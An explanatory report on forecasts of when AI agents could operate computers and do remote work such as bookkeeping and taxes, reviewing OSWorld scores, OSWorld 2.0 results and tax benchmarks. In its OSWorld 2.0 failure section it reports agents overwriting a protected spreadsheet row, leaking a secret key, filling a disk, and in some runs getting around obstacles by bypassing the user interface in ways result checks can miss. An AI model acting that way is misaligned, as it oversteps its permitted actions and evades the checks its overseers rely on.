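# When AI could operate a computer and do remote knowledge work end to end: the forecasts and their record

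## What is being forecast and how such forecasts are scored

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and commands. Since 2023, researchers, forecasters and company heads have predicted when such agents might operate a computer as well as a person does and when they might do a remote professional's work end to end. End to end means from the request to an accepted result, with no person doing or repairing any step.

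In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated four years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI estimated 40. These three were answering the same question, but other forecasts about AI and work concern quite different events. Checking a forecast requires knowing which event the forecaster meant and how likely they thought it was.

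### How a computer-use agent works

The core of the agent is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A separate program takes screenshots, passes them to the model, and carries out the actions the model returns. This program is part of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude AI models, gives the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends Claude the request and a list of 17 possible actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the display. Claude first selects a screenshot, which the program takes and sends back. Claude then selects a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down to open the web browser, and the program clicks there and sends a new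 screenshot. Next, Claude selects a click near the top of the browser window, the typing of "pictures of cats" and another screenshot. The cycle repeats until Claude replies in plain text without selecting an action, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the same loop in two expressions:

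a_t ~ π(· | q, h_t), then (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)

Here q is the task and h_t is the history of everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. The agent π uses these to select an action a_t. The software S then moves from state s_t to state s_{t+1} and displays a new observation o_{t+1}, usually a screenshot.

The agent receives only the observation, not the state, so if a payment fails without any message on the screen, the next screenshot looks much as it would if the payment had gone through. The history also grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens, the units of text and image it processes. A screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent drops the ten oldest screenshots whenever it has accumulated twenty, so late in a long job it works from its notes and its most recent screenshots.

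Anthropic also lists weaknesses that matter for office work. Claude sometimes assumes an action has succeeded without checking the result. It may be less reliable with niche programs or with several programs at once, and complex spreadsheet operations can take more than one attempt.

### Screens, commands and software interfaces

An agent can often do the same work without looking at a screen. Many programs have an application programming interface (API), a published set of commands that other programs can use. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling an hour's meeting in Google Calendar. An agent can book the meeting with a single API call, whereas an agent using the screen has to open the page, find the day, fill in the fields and click to save.

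A screen agent can in principle use anything a person can see, while an API covers only what its makers chose to expose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this as trading clear meaning for coverage, because an API command has precise arguments, while the effect of a click depends on the window layout, the timing and which field is active. Agents can also use the command line, where they type instructions and get text back. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that command-line agents run the same loop with cleaner feedback, because the computer returns a code for success or failure. But their mistakes are harder to undo.

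Agents that work through the screen now seem about as reliable as those that use APIs, although Zhang and colleagues judged them less reliable in March 2025. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same models the same tasks through the screen and through APIs. The results were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the screen was ahead in two of four sets of tasks. The tasks involved navigating buildings and marking objects in images, so they are only indirect evidence about work on accounts or contracts, but Aggarwal and Welleck also cite other researchers' tests in which the strongest agents did as well through the screen as through APIs. Screen agents are still slower, because many clicks take longer than one API call.

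The routes are also merging. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write short programs that operate the mouse and keyboard, so that one step can contain many actions, including repeated and conditional ones. Click-by-click control remains available. The route matters for a test such as OSWorld, which gives agents tasks in real desktop applications, but much less for a forecast about finished work, because a client who receives correct accounts has no reason to care how the agent entered the figures.

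### What counts as remote knowledge work

Epoch AI defines remote work as work that people can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Remote knowledge work, in the same sense, is paid work that requires only a computer and a connection.

To estimate how much of the economy is remote work, Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks were labeled remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home. Epoch AI suggests that their figure was higher because they asked what people could manage from home in a pandemic, when everyone accepted a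 lower standard. A doctor's video appointment, for example, counted then but might not now. "All remote jobs" can therefore mean a small part of the economy or more than a third of it, depending on how strictly "remote" is defined.

### Five milestones

Forecasts about AI and computer work usually concern one of five events:

1. Short tasks on a computer: an agent completes a single, well-specified piece of work.
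2. A week-long bounded job: it completes a project with many parts and a definite end.
3. Learning a job as an employee does: it gets better at one particular job through experience and feedback, and keeps the improvement.
4. Nearly all remote jobs automatable: AI could do them at acceptable quality and cost, whether or not anyone uses it that way.
5. Nearly all remote jobs automated: AI does them in practice.

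A bookkeeper's job shows how much these differ. The United States had about 1.6 million jobs for bookkeepers and similar clerks in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. These clerks post transactions, assign each to an account, produce balance sheets and income statements, and reconcile or report any differences they find. Many also handle payroll, chase overdue bills and deal with clients. Some visit clients or prepare cash for the bank, which can't be done remotely, so the example here is a bookkeeper who keeps the books of several small firms from home.

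An AI agent may well manage a short task, such as entering a supplier's invoice under the right account, and still not be dependable enough for the firm to stop checking its work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, all written and solved beforehand by accounting and bookkeeping experts. In July 2026, no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight tries. The best model completed 21.5% correctly at least once in eight tries. Newer models have come out since then, but the gap between the two measures will matter for them too, because an employer can't hand over a task that an agent gets right only some of the time.

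In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do a firm's taxes end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to collect receipts from different websites, notice what is missing, email people for their invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. Most of these steps are short tasks, but an agent that handles every invoice correctly might still fail at the whole job, because it must also keep track of the steps for days, wait for replies and realise that a document nobody mentioned ought to exist.

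An agent could finish that return without learning anything from it. Human clerks typically train on the job, for example alongside an experienced colleague, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. After six months, our bookkeeper knows that one client's "miscellaneous" payments are nearly always travel, and that another wants a phone call before any large correction. If the agent needs the same instructions again next year, it has done a bounded job but hasn't learned the bookkeeper's role. Patel gives even odds that AI will be able to learn on the job as a human does, in any white-collar work, by 2032.

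An AI that could fully replace this bookkeeper would cover only one occupation. *AI Timelines* asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of *current* fully remote jobs. That includes lawyers, designers, engineers and everyone else who worked remotely in 2023, but not jobs invented later. One commenter there reasoned that such an AI would need to handle software projects that take a skilled person a week, so the ability to complete bounded projects looks like a necessary step. It is less clear whether human-like learning is also necessary. Cotra thought AI could transform the economy without a very strong ability to learn from the material in front of it, though this would take more engineering work.

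The last step depends on employers as much as on AI. AI might be able to do every bookkeeper's work while most firms kept their bookkeepers, because the owner trusts a particular person, the contract runs another two years, or nobody has time to change the system. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software to keep handling more of the routine entries and projects a 6% fall in these clerks' jobs between 2024 and 2034. Someone could accept that employment projection and also expect AI to be capable of the whole job by 2028, if they think firms will adopt it slowly. Participants in the discussion below *AI Timelines* had to clarify that the 99% forecasts concern jobs being automatable, not actually automated. Kokotajlo expected the actual automation of all work, including physical jobs, to come later.

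### Median dates, ranges and deadlines

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2050 has a median of 2030 and an 80% probability range of 2026 to 2050. The median is four years after the start of that range and twenty years before its end. Lopsided forecasts like this are common when people think that something will either come soon or meet an obstacle nobody knows how to remove. Patel calls his own distributions very wide, and thinks the yearly chance of general human-level AI will drop after 2030, when companies can no longer keep multiplying the computing power they use for training.

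A deadline is a date by which someone predicts the event will have happened. It may come with any probability or none, so "by the end of 2026" could express near certainty or a slight lean. A scenario describes one way events might go. Kokotajlo wrote one in 2023 with dated stages, and a reader later found his predictions for 2024 somewhat too aggressive. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario had been a thought experiment and had never been his median forecast, which was about a year later than the scenario's dates.

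A median date that passes without the event does not refute the forecaster, because even a good forecaster should miss about half of their 50% forecasts. A long run of misses is stronger evidence against them. If the 50% probabilities were right, ten independent forecasts would all miss only once in 1,024 times. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. If progress in computer use turned out slower than expected, a dozen forecasts that relied on it would fail together, and those failures would be closer to one mistake than to twelve.

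### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single yes-or-no event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
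|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One wrong 90% forecast therefore adds as much to the total score as 81 right ones. Always forecasting 90% gives a better average score than always forecasting 50% only if the events happen more than 70% of the time.

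Squaring the error also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who says p can expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Overstating or understating one's confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

A median forecast gives an event a 50% chance of happening by the median date, so its score on that date is the same whether or not the event has happened. It is informative only when compared with other forecasts of the same event by the same date. If one forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%, they score 0.25 and 0.0025 if it isn't reached by then, and 0.25 and about 0.90 if it is. A deadline with no stated probability can't be scored until someone supplies one. A missed deadline scores 0.36 if the speaker meant 60%, and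 0.81 if the speaker meant 90%.

Each of these calculations needs an outcome of 0 or 1. Employment records will eventually show whether a job has been automated in practice. No such record exists for whether a job could be automated, and the best available evidence for that comes from giving AI systems the work and checking what they produce.

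## OSWorld: testing whether AI can operate a computer

OSWorld is a widely used benchmark in which an agent does small jobs on a working computer and a program checks the result. For *OSWorld* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues collected 369 tasks from forums, tutorials and their own experience. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, and involve ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program and the LibreOffice office suite. In one example from Epoch AI, which later reviewed every task, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation.

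### How a task works

Each task takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. A setup program copies in the files and opens the right windows, so the agent starts with work already in progress. Besides clicking and typing, the agent can report that it is waiting, that it has finished or that the task is impossible. In the 2024 tests, it had at most 15 steps per task.

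When the agent stops, a script written for that task examines the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, for example, the script retrieves the cookies and checks whether any of Amazon's remain. The agent can pass by any method, including one nobody expected. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

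College students completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of about two minutes per task. The best AI model in April 2024 completed 12.24%, and no model completed more than 6.57% of the tasks that combined several programs. The models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated the same action or got stuck when an unexpected window opened.

The students' 72% became the human baseline, but it is a modest standard. Some of the students were probably learning unfamiliar programs, and Epoch AI assumes that their failures came from ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. An experienced office worker given clear, working tasks might therefore score well above 72%.

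### The 2025 repairs

The researchers spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before releasing them, but users still reported about 300 problems. About ten people spent two months fixing them, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark.

Many of the problems came from live websites. Some sites had begun to block agents as bots, and an internet speed-testing site had removed the export feature that one task required. In other tasks, the script rejected correct work. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably double-space the blank line between them or leave it alone, and the repaired script had to accept both.

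The team mostly changed the grading scripts rather than the instructions, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. It also moved the tests to cloud servers, where 50 virtual machines could run at once. The best system in July 2025 completed 60.76% of the tasks on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. The rules on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website allow testers to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so many later results cover 361 tasks.

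Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks even after the repairs. In one, a user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the cells of a spreadsheet are too big. The script accepts any reduction, including one that makes the sheet unreadably small. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites and may become harder or impossible as those sites change. XLANG Lab has also continued to edit instructions, so scores from different months may come from slightly different tests.

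### From 12% to 86%

The best score was 24.5% at the end of 2024 and 72.6% a year later, less than one task above the human baseline. The lead over humans became clearer in 2026. The benchmark tracker LLM Stats lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from March, at 75.0%. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 85.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 78.7% in June. The highest score the tracking site Steel.dev had recorded by September 30 was 86.1%, for Qwen3.8-Max.

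Some of the early rise probably came from the repairs, because an agent can't pass a task whose script rejects correct answers. But the July 2025 repairs can't explain the 25 points that agents gained afterward. Agents have clearly passed the published baseline, the students' 72%, but their lead over people on today's tasks is uncertain. XLANG Lab kept using that baseline after fixing the tasks, and the students would presumably have done better on the fixed version too.

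Further gains on this test will be hard to interpret. If about 10% of the tasks are still broken, a score of 86% may be close to the highest an agent can get.

### What forecasters expected

Several groups predicted these scores. The largest forecasting effort for 2025 was a survey by the publication AI Digest, which 421 people answered around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. A much smaller group answered the same question on the forecasting website Metaculus, under the title *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024). A later Metaculus question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, covered the period before September 2026.

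The fourth forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It describes, stage by stage, how AI might automate its own development. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) notes that the chapter on mid-2025 contains only two predictions with numbers, one of them for OSWorld.

| Forecast | Deadline | Predicted best score | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
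| AI Digest survey, 421 people | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 65% | 60.8% in late July |
| Metaculus, June 2025, 11 people | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| Metaculus, 143 people | Before September 2026 | 87.4% | 86.1% by September 30 |

The AI Digest forecasters expected fast progress but still underestimated it. They predicted a gain of about 35 points in a year, and agents gained 48. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. However, the benchmark changed in the middle of the year, so the final scores came from a different version of the test than the one the forecasters had seen.

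The Metaculus group's forecast was within a third of a percentage point of the actual score, though the group made it with half the year already gone. The group gave a 50% chance that the score would fall between 62.9% and 82.3%, so the forecast's accuracy was partly luck.

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025, which was slightly too early. At the time of the prediction, OpenAI's agent Operator had 38%. "Mid-2025" is vague, but the best score on the repaired test was still about four points short in late July. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, Agent S3, running on GPT-5, passed the predicted level on October 3. If the deadline was the end of August, that was about a month late. This fits the same team's later estimate, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), that events in the scenario as a whole were moving 70–90% as fast as predicted.

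Forecasting these scores well is weak evidence of knowing when AI will replace remote workers. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the questions as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much the scores matter. It contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Erdil, who gave the 40-year estimate for remote jobs in 2023.

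### What a high score meant

The forecasters were predicting success on quite small tasks. Epoch AI reports that most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and a typical one needs six. Only about 5% need more than 50. Adding page numbers to a document or saving a spreadsheet in another format is usually one part of a larger job.

High scores also depend less on using the screen than the name "computer use" suggests. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with a short program, such as one that fills every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. The score therefore partly measures programming skill. It also partly measures how well the agent guesses what people mean. One instruction is to "align" a text box to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether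 that meant moving the box or the text inside it.

Passing the first OSWorld showed that agents could handle short requests in real programs, which they nearly always failed in April 2024. The test's use of Linux and free software probably matters little, because companies have strong reasons to train their agents on Windows and Microsoft Office too. The more serious limitation is that almost none of the tasks resemble an afternoon's work, in which information is scattered across several programs and instructions change along the way.

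### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a second benchmark around that kind of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. The team replaced live websites with 31 of its own, including imitation email, banking and team-chat services, so the tasks no longer break when somebody redesigns a page.

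In one task the user wants to claim travel expenses. The agent has to read the company's policy, find the receipts in an email account and match them with charges on a bank statement. The claim form also requires employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should stop and ask. A program plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. The tax work in Patel's forecast involves many of the same difficulties, spread over a week.

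Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether a field in the claim contains the right amount. Scripts check most of them, and an AI model judges the rest, which account for about 12% of the marks. There are two ways to add up the results:

- Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint.
- The partial score is the average share of the marks that the agent earns per task.

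If an agent fills in 90% of each expense claim correctly and gets the rest wrong, its partial score is 90% but its full completion rate is zero.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 a task. The same model had completed about 83% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 a task and fully completed 13.0%. Its partial score was slightly higher than that of the older Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% against 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks, which matters more when nobody is available to finish the work.

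### Why failures must cluster

The gap between 54.8% and 20.6% may look large, but it is much smaller than chance alone would produce. Suppose that an agent had a 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, and that passing one made no difference to its chances on the others. Its chance of passing all 27 would be

0.548²⁷ ≈ 0.00000009

or about one in 11 million. Even on a task with only five checkpoints it would succeed just 5% of the time. Such an agent would complete almost none of the 108 tasks, whereas Opus 4.8 completed about 22. To complete that many with independent checkpoints, an agent would have to pass about 94% of them.

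So the failures must cluster in certain tasks. The completed tasks alone contribute 20.6 points to the partial score. The remaining 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks that Opus 4.8 didn't complete, on which it earned an average of about 43% of the marks (34.2 ÷ 79.4).

One cause is that some tasks are harder than others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* analysis gave each AI model one ability score and each task one difficulty score, and used these to predict which tasks each model would complete. When it compared a success with a failure, neither of which had been used to set the scores, it rated the success as more likely about 94% of the time. The same eight models appear under several test settings, which probably made prediction easier, but failures scattered at random would still be unlikely to produce this result.

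Checkpoints within a task also depend on each other. An agent that misses the new email about its expense claim may get the total, the attachments and the explanation wrong, and lose marks for all three.

### How the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues studied records of the agents' work and concluded that the agents failed far more often by losing track of the job than by making basic clicking or coding errors, which were rare. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrules an earlier instruction while the agent is reading something else, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to carry on with the old plan. Yuan and colleagues found that agents scored lowest on tasks like this, where they had to work out unstated facts, keep track of many items or reconcile conflicting records.

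The agents also rarely checked or corrected their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on fixing mistakes. In the expenses task, one agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but submitted the claim with details missing. When information was unavailable, weaker agents often guessed or left a gap. Some submitted a visa application without the required evidence of funds, although they could have asked the user for it.

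The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than about 2 hours 45 minutes. Many short tasks were also hard for them. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. On a hotel booking page, for example, a person can easily close an advertisement that drifts across the screen, but the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot. Forecasts that extrapolate from the length of software tasks AI can complete may therefore be too optimistic about office work that depends on timing or on judging images and video.

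The two leading companies' models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 tended to edit the underlying files with code, and in the purchasing task it overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 used the visible program more and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed one person's approval. These comparisons rest on one run per model, so they describe tendencies and can't establish that one method is better.

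Some mistakes would worry an employer even when the task succeeded. One agent published a project with a secret access key still in its files. Another noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. In about a third of the runs the researchers examined for safety, the agent got around an obstacle by bypassing the interface a user would see, which a checkpoint on the final result can't always detect.

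### Scores since the launch

Agents improved quickly over the summer. In September 2026 Anthropic published both kinds of score for three of its models, each an average over five runs:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |

These results suggest that the rate of full completion doubled in about three months, but the test had also changed. XLANG Lab released a revised set of tasks in August, and Anthropic made further corrections to the setup and grading. Steel.dev lists a separate run by Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the benchmark, in which Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of the tasks, about eight percentage points lower than in Anthropic's run. Even the lower figure is well above the 20.6% at launch. Progress on work that takes people an hour or two has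 been fast enough to support fairly early dates for small, well-defined projects, though somebody still needs to check all the work of an agent that finishes only two tasks in five.

The highest score so far is 89.3%, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026. This is a partial score on the offline tasks in version 2.1 of the benchmark, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives no full completion rate. The page lists Fable 5.1 at 83.5% on the same tasks, compared with that model's 77.9% in September, so at least some of the apparent rise since the summer comes from the different test.

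A partial-credit score doesn't show how many tasks a model fully completed unless we also know its average score on the unfinished ones. If Fable 5.2 averaged 62% on the tasks it didn't finish, as Fable 5.1 did in September, it completed about 72% of all tasks. If it now makes smaller mistakes and averaged 80% on them, it completed only about 47%.

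## The forecast that an agent will do a business's taxes

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person an hour or two, but preparing a small business's tax return can take a week, much of it spent finding documents and waiting for replies. According to Dwarkesh Patel, two researchers at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected an agent to do this by the end of 2026. Patel himself gives even odds that one will by 2028. The 2026 deadline has almost arrived, but the researchers' own words were more cautious than Patel's summary.

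### What Douglas and Bricken said

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 podcast interview, Patel suggested that computer use might be where language models were in 2007, with years of new techniques still to discover. Douglas disagreed because he saw no fundamental difference between operating a computer and writing software, where agents were already improving quickly. Companies can train both skills with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader rewards the successful attempts. Douglas thought that computer use was only slightly harder to grade than coding, and that AI companies had worked more on coding because it was more valuable.

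Patel then asked about particular jobs and dates:

| What the agent would do | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply three effects in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | Douglas: "Totally" |
| Book a flight | May 2026 | Douglas: "Yeah, totally" |
| Do Patel's taxes | May 2026 | Douglas: not "with a high degree of trust" |
| Handle receipts for company expense reports, reliably | End of 2026 | Douglas: "Absolutely" |
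| Do all of Patel's taxes, reliably | End of 2026 | Douglas: only "if someone cares about it" |
| Tell the user which points it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Douglas: yes, though this would be "somewhat tricky" |

By "someone", Douglas meant a person at an AI company who would train a model to interpret the tax code. Bricken was a little bolder and said that an agent would do the taxes if asked, but added that it would need a memory and access to all of Patel's accounts. Patel complained that a forecast with such a condition was not a real prediction.

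A month later, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that the pair expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. In his version, a user could say "Go do my taxes" and the agent would do everything from searching the user's email to submitting the return. Patel left out Douglas's condition and applied the confidence Douglas had expressed only about expense receipts to the whole return.

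Near the end of the interview, Douglas said an AI that could step into a white-collar job was very likely within two years (by May 2027) and almost guaranteed within five (by May 2030). Bricken expected companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI research stalled, because the savings on salaries would easily pay for collecting training data on each job.

### What the job demands

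The agent would start by collecting records from email, shopping accounts and chat messages. Searching for receipts is fairly easy, but a tax return can look complete even when a tenth of the records are missing. The agent must therefore also check for missing records, perhaps by comparing the receipts with a bank statement to find payments without a matching receipt.

The agent would then have to chase the missing invoices. Writing an email takes seconds, but the supplier may answer four days later, attach the wrong document or never reply, so the agent would have to remember every request and follow up at the right time.

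Deciding whether some expenses are deductible takes judgment. Patel asked the researchers about a hotel booking at Marina Bay and whether the champagne was a business expense. An agent can look up the rules on deductions, but only the owner knows who drank the champagne and why. The agent therefore has to recognize whether it is missing tax knowledge, which it can research, or facts, which it should ask the owner about.

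An agent can ask the owner questions and still do the work end to end, because a human manager would have to ask too. It would be guessing if it asked about none of the year's 400 payments, but if it asks about all of them, the owner is doing the job.

Finally, the agent has to complete Form 1040 and send it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). This is the main US income tax form for individuals, and many small business owners also use it. Filing is harder to undo than a spreadsheet mistake, and the owner remains legally responsible for the return's contents.

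### Tests of tax and bookkeeping work

AI can now do the calculations almost perfectly if it has all the information and uses the right method. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested models on 51 returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark based on the work of tax analysts at the software company Column Tax. Each case supplied the taxpayer's details, so the models did not have to find or request any information. The table gives the share of returns that each model got entirely right.

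| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the return directly | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Calculate it directly, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Write a tax program in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Write, run and debug a tax program | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |

A model wrote the program by translating the official forms and instructions into code. It debugged the code on solved returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. The researchers then ran the finished code on the TaxCalcBench returns, which the model had never seen. The percentages are consistent with about 50 returns for the direct calculations and 40 for the programs, so the two halves of the table may not cover the same returns, but the differences between methods are too large for this to explain.

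Without a program or web search, GPT-6 calculated 83% of individual boxes correctly but only 38% of whole returns, because one wrong figure can make the totals that depend on it wrong. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because a business can buy tax software that does the arithmetic. Douglas had expected agents to be able to click through such software by May 2026.

Questions that need research are harder. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers US corporate tax, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.6% in September 2026. The top score on calculations was 88%, but no model scored above 74% on forms and filings or on deciding which rules and rulings apply.

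Results for bookkeeping vary widely with the task. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the leading AI models classified 2,000 transactions from four businesses better than outsourced accountants did. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best general-purpose models scored about 77% on a test by the software company DualEntry, which required them to create records such as bills and journal entries. Digits and DualEntry both sell accounting products, so they have an interest in the results. In the independent APEX-Accounting test, models almost never completed a task correctly on every try. Unlike classifying a transaction, which is one short decision, reconciling an account requires many correct decisions in a row.

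Some people in the industry think these tests understate what AI can do. *"AI can't do accounting" benchmarks are asking the wrong question*, an opinion article from another vendor, published in Accounting Today, objects that the tests don't resemble the systems accounting firms used in the 2026 tax season. Han and colleagues' results partly support this, since the same model went from 38% to 100% when it used a different method, and a specialist product can build in the better method.

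Agents that prepare tax returns already exist. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) describes one that, according to its maker, handles nearly every part of preparing a Form 1040, including parts that depend on context. Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation* promotes agents that prepare simple returns, but a professional reviews the returns and handles the exceptions, so the agents do not yet do the work end to end. *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes* (Cutajar, 2026) warns that other people skip the review, but this does not show that their returns are correct.

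Two projects at Columbia University's DAPLab come closer to the job Patel described, though neither project's description mentions chasing suppliers for a week. *TaxLab* tests how well agents file individual returns interactively and traces where their mistakes begin. *TaxBench*, still under development in July 2026, is meant to test whether agents ask for missing information and apply the rules in the right order.

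### What Dots and Muse can do

Two large companies began offering always-on personal agents in September 2026. Meta's Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips, according to Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (2026). OpenAI's Dots are aimed more at work, and OpenAI says they handle tasks such as scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

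The best evidence on Dots comes from journalists who have tried them. Casey Newton, who wrote about the launch in *OpenAI connects the Dots* (2026), gave his Dot several office jobs. According to the news summary *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), it answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. It also helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. That form required some of the same skills as a tax return, but Newton's trial was short and he was there to supervise.

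Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, reported using his Dot more and more in the days after the launch, but he also ran into practical limits. Each user could have only one Dot, it could connect to only one Mac at a time, and he couldn't search its long conversation for something it had produced earlier. A business with records on several computers would notice all three limits.

Reviews of Muse are mixed. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, called it "actually pretty good". The News International's *Meta's Muse AI took over real life tasks, here's where it failed* (2026) reports failures in another writer's trial, which covered email, credit cards, health data and children's schedules.

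These agents can find documents, write messages and fill in forms. Because they keep running in the background, they can also wait for a reply, which an ordinary chatbot can't do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund once the user approves. This is the company's description of its own product, and it includes no success rate. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which Dots or Muse prepared and filed a business's taxes.

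### Patel's reasons for expecting delay

Patel's essay gave three reasons to bet against the forecast coming true by the end of 2026. One was slow feedback. An agent might have to work for two hours before a grader could tell whether it had succeeded, which would lengthen each training attempt, and processing screenshots would require more computation. In the interview, Bricken had suggested that models could master the basics and then practice only the difficult parts, as people do.

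Slow feedback has not prevented fast progress on tasks of about that length. The share of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that agents fully completed rose quickly over the summer of 2026, even allowing for the changes to the test. Progress might have been faster still with quicker feedback, but AI companies rarely publish enough about their training to show whether it would have been.

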